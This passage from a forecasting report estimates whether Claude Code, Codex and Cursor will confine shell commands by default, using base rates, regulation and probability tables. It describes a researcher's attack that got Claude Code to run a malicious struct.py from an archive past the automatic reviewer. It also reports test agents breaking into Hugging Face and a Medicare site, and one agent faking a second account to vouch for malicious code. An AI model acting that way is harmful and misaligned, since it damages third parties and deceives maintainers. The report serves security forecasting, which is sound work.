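These controls protect employees but may weaken the pressure for a safer default, because the biggest customers have less reason to demand protection for everyone else once they can protect themselves. This happened with Office macros, which organisations could block long before Microsoft blocked them for ordinary users. Stricter limits on agents will probably also appear in company settings first.

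### Law and official guidance

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the only binding rule considered here. Shan notes that its reporting duties start in September 2026. From 11 December 2027, the Act requires products with digital elements to come with a secure-by-default configuration. That requirement should cover a coding agent that people in the EU download and run.

The Act does not specify which files an agent may read or when it must ask for approval. Its security requirements depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so a vendor could argue that an automatic reviewer is secure enough without a sandbox. The deadline makes a change somewhat more likely in late 2027, when vendors have to justify their defaults, but it doesn't guarantee any particular limit.

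American and allied agencies have given stricter advice, but it is less binding. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners released guidance on agents (CISA, 2026; full text in Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). The agencies say that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, though many companies already use them for much more than that.

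The agencies recommend under the heading "Secure by default" that an uncertain agent stop and pass the problem to a person, whereas Claude Code's auto mode turns to the user only after repeated blocks. But the agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, which resembles automatic review, so both Anthropic and its critics could cite the document.

The guidance can change defaults only indirectly, when buyers ask vendors to follow it. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells clients to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduce risk. Law firms earn money from compliance work, but the prediction is reasonable because a company that ignored official advice would have trouble defending itself after an incident. Insurers could add to this pressure, though it is unclear whether they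 have influenced any agent's defaults.

NIST's effort is even further from a default setting. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme, launched in February 2026, to support industry-led standards, shared protocols and research on agent security. One of its aims is to get agents widely adopted. Its guidelines will be voluntary, according to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). They may well shape how agents prove their identity, but they won't oblige Anthropic or Cursor to turn anything on.

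In October, after the escapes at OpenAI, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends limiting agents to the access they need and, where possible, to a strict allowlist of network destinations. It also advises organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. A home user running Codex is well outside their main audience.

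### Should better models get wider access?

The best argument against applying this history to agents is that an agent isn't really like a stranger's script. npm had to restrict all packages because it couldn't make the next unknown one more trustworthy, whereas an agent's maker can train and test a model and improve the next one. Companies similarly give new staff limited access and widen it as they prove reliable. On this view, today's strict defaults are a probation period and would normally loosen over time.

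There is some evidence for this. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and understanding what users wanted. They hope agents will eventually have the same permissions as employees. In April 2026 they wrote, "We do not live in that future today", but added in a footnote that it might arrive as soon as late 2026. Even the cautious joint guidance recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages.

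But a better model can also do more damage when it fails. The expected harm from a task is the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure. Suppose one agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and can ruin a project worth $10,000. Its expected harm is $1 per task. A better agent fails in only 1 of every 100,000 tasks, but its owner lets it manage a service whose loss would cost $1 million. Its expected harm is $10 per task, ten times that of the less reliable agent.

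Anthropic makes the same distinction. It says better safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents gain capability and access. It held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the possible damage was too great. But Anthropic also argues that the growing value of agents' work is a reason to adopt them, provided that products can limit the damage.

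Comparing agents to employees doesn't justify unlimited access either. A trusted accountant may approve payments without asking a manager each time, but still have a spending limit and no key to the server room. Employees can also be tricked, as the phishing exercise at Anthropic showed. Greater trust is a good reason to require approval less often, but a weaker reason to grant access that a task doesn't need.

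The argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of stricter approval than against forecasts of tighter limits on reach. This fits the changes of 2026, when vendors removed many human approvals but made few large changes to reach. If vendors start widening file or network access by default each time they release a better model, the history of untrusted code will be a poor guide to reach as well.

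### Adjustments for a forecast

The older record gives a starting rate of roughly 9 percent a year for a default that has not yet changed. For an agent, a forecaster should raise the estimate if:

- the vendor already offers the limit as an option and has it working on the operating system in question;
- the change closes one narrow route, such as following links on a web page, and leaves users another way to do the work;
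- a researcher has demonstrated an attack that the limit would stop;
- an incident has harmed the vendor itself or many of its large customers;
- the product is sold in the EU and the question closes after 11 December 2027, though this deserves only a small increase.

The estimate should be lower if:

- the limit would block access that many ordinary tasks need, such as most websites;
- an automatic reviewer already appears to handle the same danger;
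- administrators can already impose the limit, so the largest customers don't need a new default;
- the question requires people to approve more actions than they do now, which deserves the largest reduction;
- the change has to remain in force through several new models.

Voluntary guidance alone deserves almost no adjustment until a vendor or a large buyer acts on it.

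## Forecasting the next changes to agent defaults

The forecast "AI agents will be locked down after a disaster" would be hard to prove wrong. It has no date, and neither does the forecast in O'Reilly's *AI's 'SolarWinds Moment' Will Occur; It's Just a Matter of When*. It also doesn't specify which agents it covers or define "disaster" and "locked down." After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cut its most capable models off from the internet during training but didn't change Codex's defaults. Judges could disagree about whether that made the forecast correct.

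The sentence also combines two predictions, that a disaster will happen and that vendors will tighten defaults, and either can come true without the other. Docker kept its defaults even after people had downloaded malicious images millions of times, and PyPI stopped late uploads before anyone had abused them.

### A question with an answer

The coding agent forecasts below cover Cursor and the terminal versions of Claude Code and Codex. They follow the earlier rules for settling forecasts and assume a new installation on a Mac under an individual paid plan.

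Product lists go out of date quickly. In May 2026, as Willison noted, Google announced that its open-source terminal agent, Gemini CLI, would stop working with Google's AI subscription plans on 18 June and that the closed-source Antigravity CLI would replace it. A January forecast about Gemini CLI would have needed a rule for handling the replacement. In the forecasts here, a product's official successor takes its place. If there is no successor, the question covers the remaining products.

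Agents count as "locked down" here if Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all run shell commands inside an operating-system sandbox by default on 31 December 2027. This definition is specific enough that two people would score the forecast the same way. Codex and Cursor already met it in autumn 2026, so the outcome depends mostly on Claude Code, whose sandbox is optional.

### Working out one probability

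The 18 older defaults changed at a rate of about 9.4 percent a year. The table adjusts that rate for Claude Code's sandbox. The multipliers it uses are judgements, listed so that readers can replace any of them.

| Consideration | Multiply by | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for the older defaults | | 9.4% |
| Claude Code has a working optional sandbox, and both rivals have one on by default | 2 | 18.8% |
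| Anthropic revises this product's defaults often | 1.5 | 28.2% |
| A researcher has beaten auto mode | 1.25 | 35.3% |
| A sandbox makes some builds and tests fail | 0.7 | 24.7% |
| An automatic reviewer already covers much of the danger | 0.7 | 17.3% |

Most of the doubling is due to the rivals, Codex and Cursor, which show that developers will put up with a sandbox, although a stricter rival never led Kubernetes to change its default. The optional sandbox by itself justifies little of the increase. Eleven of the older practices have a date for their first optional defence, and six of those changed in a combined 64 years from that date, which is also about 9 percent a year.

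Anthropic changed Claude Code's approval defaults several times between August and October 2026, so it has more occasions to reconsider the sandbox than npm or Docker had. This factor is smaller because the frequency of changes doesn't indicate which way the next one will go.

According to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August that his attack on auto mode worked 80 percent of the time. The attack got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive, then run Python code that loaded the standard `base64` module. This made Python load a malicious file, `struct.py`, from the archive. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the automatic reviewer blocked the command.

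A sandbox would still have let the file run, but it could have stopped the malware from changing other folders or contacting an unapproved site. Scott Logic's *Choosing the right tool safety approach for coding agents* (2026) explains that checking commands before they run is generally not enough, because an agent needs to run code it has just written, and that code can do what the checks were supposed to prevent. The factor is only 1.25 because researchers had also published warnings about many of the older defaults, and those warnings often changed nothing for years.

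The rate should be lower for two reasons. First, sandboxes interfere with ordinary development. In *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, Alderson suspects that desktop operating systems need some redesign, along the lines of phones, to cope with agents. Second, Anthropic has a reviewer that it considers effective and that rarely interrupts anyone.

The end of 2027 is 1.07 years after 5 December 2026, so the chance of a change by then is 1 − e^(−0.173 × 1.07), or 17 percent. The chance of a change by the end of 2029, 3.07 years after the same date, is 41 percent.

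The sandbox also has to be on when the question closes. If there is a 5 percent chance that Anthropic has suspended or reversed the change by then, the probability is 16 percent for the end of 2027 and 39 percent for the end of 2029. Codex and Cursor must also keep their sandboxes. If the chance that both do is 95 percent for 2027 and 85 percent for 2029, the probability for all three agents is 15 percent for 2027 and 33 percent for 2029.

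Other reasonable inputs move the Claude Code figure a good deal:

| Input | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| As worked above | 16% | 39% |
| Older rate with no adjustments | 9% | 24% |
| Low end of the older rate, 5 percent a year | 9% | 23% |
| High end of the older rate, 17 percent a year | 27% | 59% |
| Older rate counted from the first serious incident, 14 percent a year | 23% | 52% |
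| Reviewer almost removes the need for a sandbox (0.3 instead of 0.7) | 7% | 19% |

Each row except the unadjusted one changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The 2029 probability ranges from about 20 to 60 percent, so the evidence doesn't support stating it to the nearest percent. The 2027 probability stays well below 50 percent in every row, so a forecaster who thinks Claude Code will probably have a default sandbox by then needs evidence from outside this history, such as an announcement from Anthropic.

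### Six dated probabilities

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, made on 5 December 2026. Each statement has to be true on the closing date itself.

| Statement | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| All three coding agents run shell commands in an operating-system sandbox by default | 15% | 33% |
| All three block network access for shell commands by default, or limit it to approved sites | 13% | 28% |
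| At least one of the three asks the user to approve every shell command by default, apart from harmless ones | 3% | 5% |
| ClawHub requires every new publisher to prove an identity or control of a web domain, beyond having a GitHub account | 10% | 20% |
| All three give the agent only short-lived credentials limited to the task by default | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Code and Codex both refuse to run without limits or approvals unless they are in a container or virtual machine | 2% | 7% |

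The network estimate is close to the sandbox estimate because the two changes would probably happen together. If Anthropic turned on Claude Code's optional sandbox by default, the sandbox's proxy would count as limiting network access to approved sites. The network estimate is slightly lower because Anthropic could confine files by default and leave the network open.

A return to human approval is unlikely because users dislike frequent prompts and, in Anthropic's test, caught few dangerous commands. It still has a small probability because a vendor might switch off its automatic reviewer after an attack and not restore it before the question closes. The question excludes HIPAA customers, who still start with manual approval.

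npm and PyPI are the best guides for ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. Both now require stronger logins from many or all publishers, but a stranger can still publish under an invented name. The estimate assumes that ClawHub has not added an identity check since early 2026. ClawHub is young and had a wave of malicious skills within weeks of becoming popular, so it might act faster than the older registries. But it chose scanning, which puts less work on honest publishers than identity checks would.

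Short-lived credentials are further along in agents that run on a company's own servers. According to Willison, Google promised in May 2026 that Gemini Spark, its personal assistant, would start each task in a fresh virtual machine and never expose the user's credentials directly to the agent. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is harder to separate from credentials, because the developer's tools often keep them in files that the agent can read. A forecast on the same question should therefore be much higher for hosted assistants.

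The last statement is about removing an option, which happened less often in the older record than changing a default. Only four of the 18 practices are known to have reached that stage, a rate of at most about 3 percent a year, and the statement comes true only if two companies each remove one. OpenAI still documents a "full access" setting for Codex that turns off both the sandbox and approval requests. Developers have a legitimate use for such a mode on a disposable machine, and a vendor can't always tell whether its agent is running on one.

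### Willison's two predictions for 2026

Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, made two relevant forecasts, each with a one-year deadline. The first was "I think this year is the year we're going to solve sandboxing". He complained that he still installed strangers' Python packages that could steal his data or delete his files. He thought the technology existed, in containers and in WebAssembly (a format for running code inside tight limits), and mainly needed to become easier to use.

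The early signs were good. Willison (2026), in *LLM digest*, listed several new sandboxing options from January alone. Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine, Docker offered isolated environments for coding agents, and the hosting company Fly.io launched cloud sandboxes for them.

By 5 December, though, a Python package installed in the ordinary way still ran with its user's full permissions, and so did Claude Code's shell commands. With less than four weeks left, the forecast is so far wrong about the problem Willison described. It was more accurate about what would be available to people willing to choose and set up a sandbox. This fits Willison's own remarks in August, when he was still looking for a productive way to run agents without access to anything they could harm.

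The second forecast was "I think we're due a Challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security". It drew on an essay by Rehberger about the "normalization of deviance", a term that Diane Vaughan coined. Willison (2025) explains in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that when an organisation ignores a safety rule without consequences, it starts to treat the shortcut as normal, until something goes wrong. This pattern is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Willison applied the idea to people, himself included, who give coding agents almost unlimited access and relax a little more each time nothing goes wrong.

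Willison admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that he had been wrong each time. Those predictions had a deadline, but later versions sometimes did not. For example, a Lenny's Newsletter summary of an interview with him gives no date for his claim that the lethal trifecta would "likely lead to an AI Challenger disaster".

Four events in the second half of 2026 could count as the disaster:

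| Event | Whose agent | Had an attacker hijacked it? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI's, during a test | No | Access to servers, passwords and some internal data |
| UK AI Security Institute test, July | The institute's, during a test | No | None known |
| Medicare statistics site, made public in September | OpenAI's, during a test run | None reported | Access to aggregate statistics and file names |
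| Binance theft, October | Binance's internal tool | Yes | About $6.3 billion stolen |

In the British case, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to Willison, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created a second account to vouch for it. In the Australian case, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines and that OpenAI had no indication it reached personal details. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) adds that OpenAI took months to disclose the incident.

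Willison (2026) took that break-in very seriously in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. But on 8 August he still hoped his forecast of a Challenger disaster would be proved wrong by the end of the year, so he evidently hadn't counted the break-in as one. He was right not to, because the forecast concerned people who let coding agents run unrestricted on their own machines, whereas OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a test.

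The Binance theft is the closest match, but no published evidence yet shows that the hijacked tool was a coding agent or that it was hijacked by prompt injection. On a strict reading of the forecast, the disaster had not happened by 5 December. Someone who counts any very large loss to which a hijacked AI tool contributed could score the forecast as correct.

Even a strict forecasting question needs careful wording. Willison first described Rehberger's attack on auto mode as a way past its protection against prompt injection. A reader then pointed out that Claude had run ordinary code in a folder that contained a trap, rather than followed hidden instructions, and Willison agreed. A question about a "prompt injection disaster" would therefore exclude a major theft by this method.

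### What a quiet year means

If Rehberger's account is right, a year without a disaster should not reassure anyone, because users take more risks the longer nothing happens. Users' settings support the claim that they are taking more risks. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026 the share who had written their own rules to allow such commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

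But a year without a disaster could also mean that the defences are improving. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to trick it into revealing a secret. Willison reports that about 6,000 attempts failed. He concluded that the AI companies' training against such attacks seemed to be working, though he still wouldn't rely on it where a mistake would be irreversible.

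The two explanations predict different things, so evidence can help decide between them. If luck is the explanation, skilled attackers who can adapt and try repeatedly should keep finding ways in. Rehberger's attack, which came within two weeks of auto mode becoming the default, is evidence for that. If the defences are the explanation, such attacks should become rarer and harder to carry out with each model. A forecaster who counts both disasters and quiet years as support for Rehberger can't find out whether that view is wrong.

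His account also says little about what vendors do after a disaster, which in the older record depended largely on who bore the harm.

### Forecasts of wider access

The opposite forecast is that agents will get more freedom because that freedom is so useful. In his talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) said he was getting "enormous value" from agents with as few restrictions as possible, but was also deeply worried about the risks. In January he took OpenClaw's sudden popularity as proof of demand for an "unfettered digital assistant", since thousands of people used it despite knowing it was vulnerable.

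Neither Willison nor the OpenAI researchers who hope to give agents an employee's permissions gave a probability or named the default that would loosen, so they predicted only a direction. Their predictions have held up well on approval, since Claude Code now makes most project edits without it, but less well on what agents can access, since Codex's network access stayed off by default and its sandbox stayed on.

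The trend in users' settings is a poor basis for extrapolation. If the share of users with such a rule kept rising five points every five weeks from June's 49.5 percent, every user would have one by the following June. Auto mode also removed much of the reason to write one.

A more likely loosening is a wider sandbox, like Cursor's move from no network access to a list of permitted sites. This report puts the chance that Codex or Cursor gives shell commands wider default file or network access than they had in December 2026 at 35 percent by the end of 2027 and 55 percent by the end of 2029. The first two statements in the table could stay true through much of that widening, since they don't depend on how long the list of permitted sites is. Anyone assessing whether agents are becoming safer should therefore also track the list's length.

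### What should change the estimates

The table gives the revised probability if one event happens in early 2027 and nothing else changes.

| Event | Statement affected | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces a default sandbox for a date at least three months before the deadline | Sandboxes, 2027 | 15% | 75% |
| Attackers steal data from many customers through Claude Code in auto mode | Sandboxes, 2027 | 15% | 35% |
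| Independent testers, free to adapt and retry, fail for months to beat auto mode | Sandboxes, 2027 | 15% | 10% |
| Codex or Cursor turns its sandbox off by default | Sandboxes, 2027 | 15% | 3% |
| An EU standard for the Cyber Resilience Act calls for confining agents by default | Sandboxes, 2029 | 33% | 45% |
| Malicious skills from ClawHub cause widespread, documented losses | Verified publishers, 2027 | 10% | 20% |
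| GitHub offers agents separate logins with narrower rights | Short-lived credentials, 2027 | 4% | 8% |

The 35 percent estimate comes from tripling the yearly rate. It is not higher because Anthropic could improve the reviewer instead, as it did after outside testers found weaknesses in it.

The original 15 percent forecast already includes the possibility of such a theft. If a theft on that scale has a one-in-five chance and would raise the forecast to 35 percent, the forecast without one must be about 10 percent, because a fifth of 35 plus four-fifths of 10 is 15. Someone who raises the forecast after a theft should therefore lower it after a period without one.

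If Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default at the end of 2027, and nothing else has changed, the estimate for 2029 should fall from 33 percent to about 24 percent, because only two years will remain.

If npm's next token restriction arrives on time in January 2027, that will be very weak evidence about changes to agent defaults, because the burst of changes at npm and pnpm did not spread to most other package ecosystems.

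### Three ways to get a much higher number

Counting optional settings makes almost any forecast look better. Claude Code has had a sandbox since October 2025, so a loose question about whether it "has sandboxing" would already resolve as yes. A vendor's internal rules can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings for OpenAI's own staff that require the sandbox and turn on automatic review. Customers can still turn the sandbox off, and they must opt in to automatic review.

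Measuring the wait from the wrong event can distort a forecast more. npm's wait was 297 days after Shai-Hulud, but by then it had been eight years since the eslint-scope attack. A forecaster who took 297 days as the average wait after an attack, and started counting from December 2026, would give Claude Code's sandbox a 73 percent chance of becoming the default by the end of 2027, compared with 16 percent in the worked estimate.

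Reversals matter most when a question closes soon after a change. A question about Anthropic's short-lived default for scripted runs of Claude Code would have resolved yes on 10 October 2026 but no on 20 October. A forecaster can allow more than 5 percent for a reversal if the vendor plans to release the change only a few weeks before the question closes.
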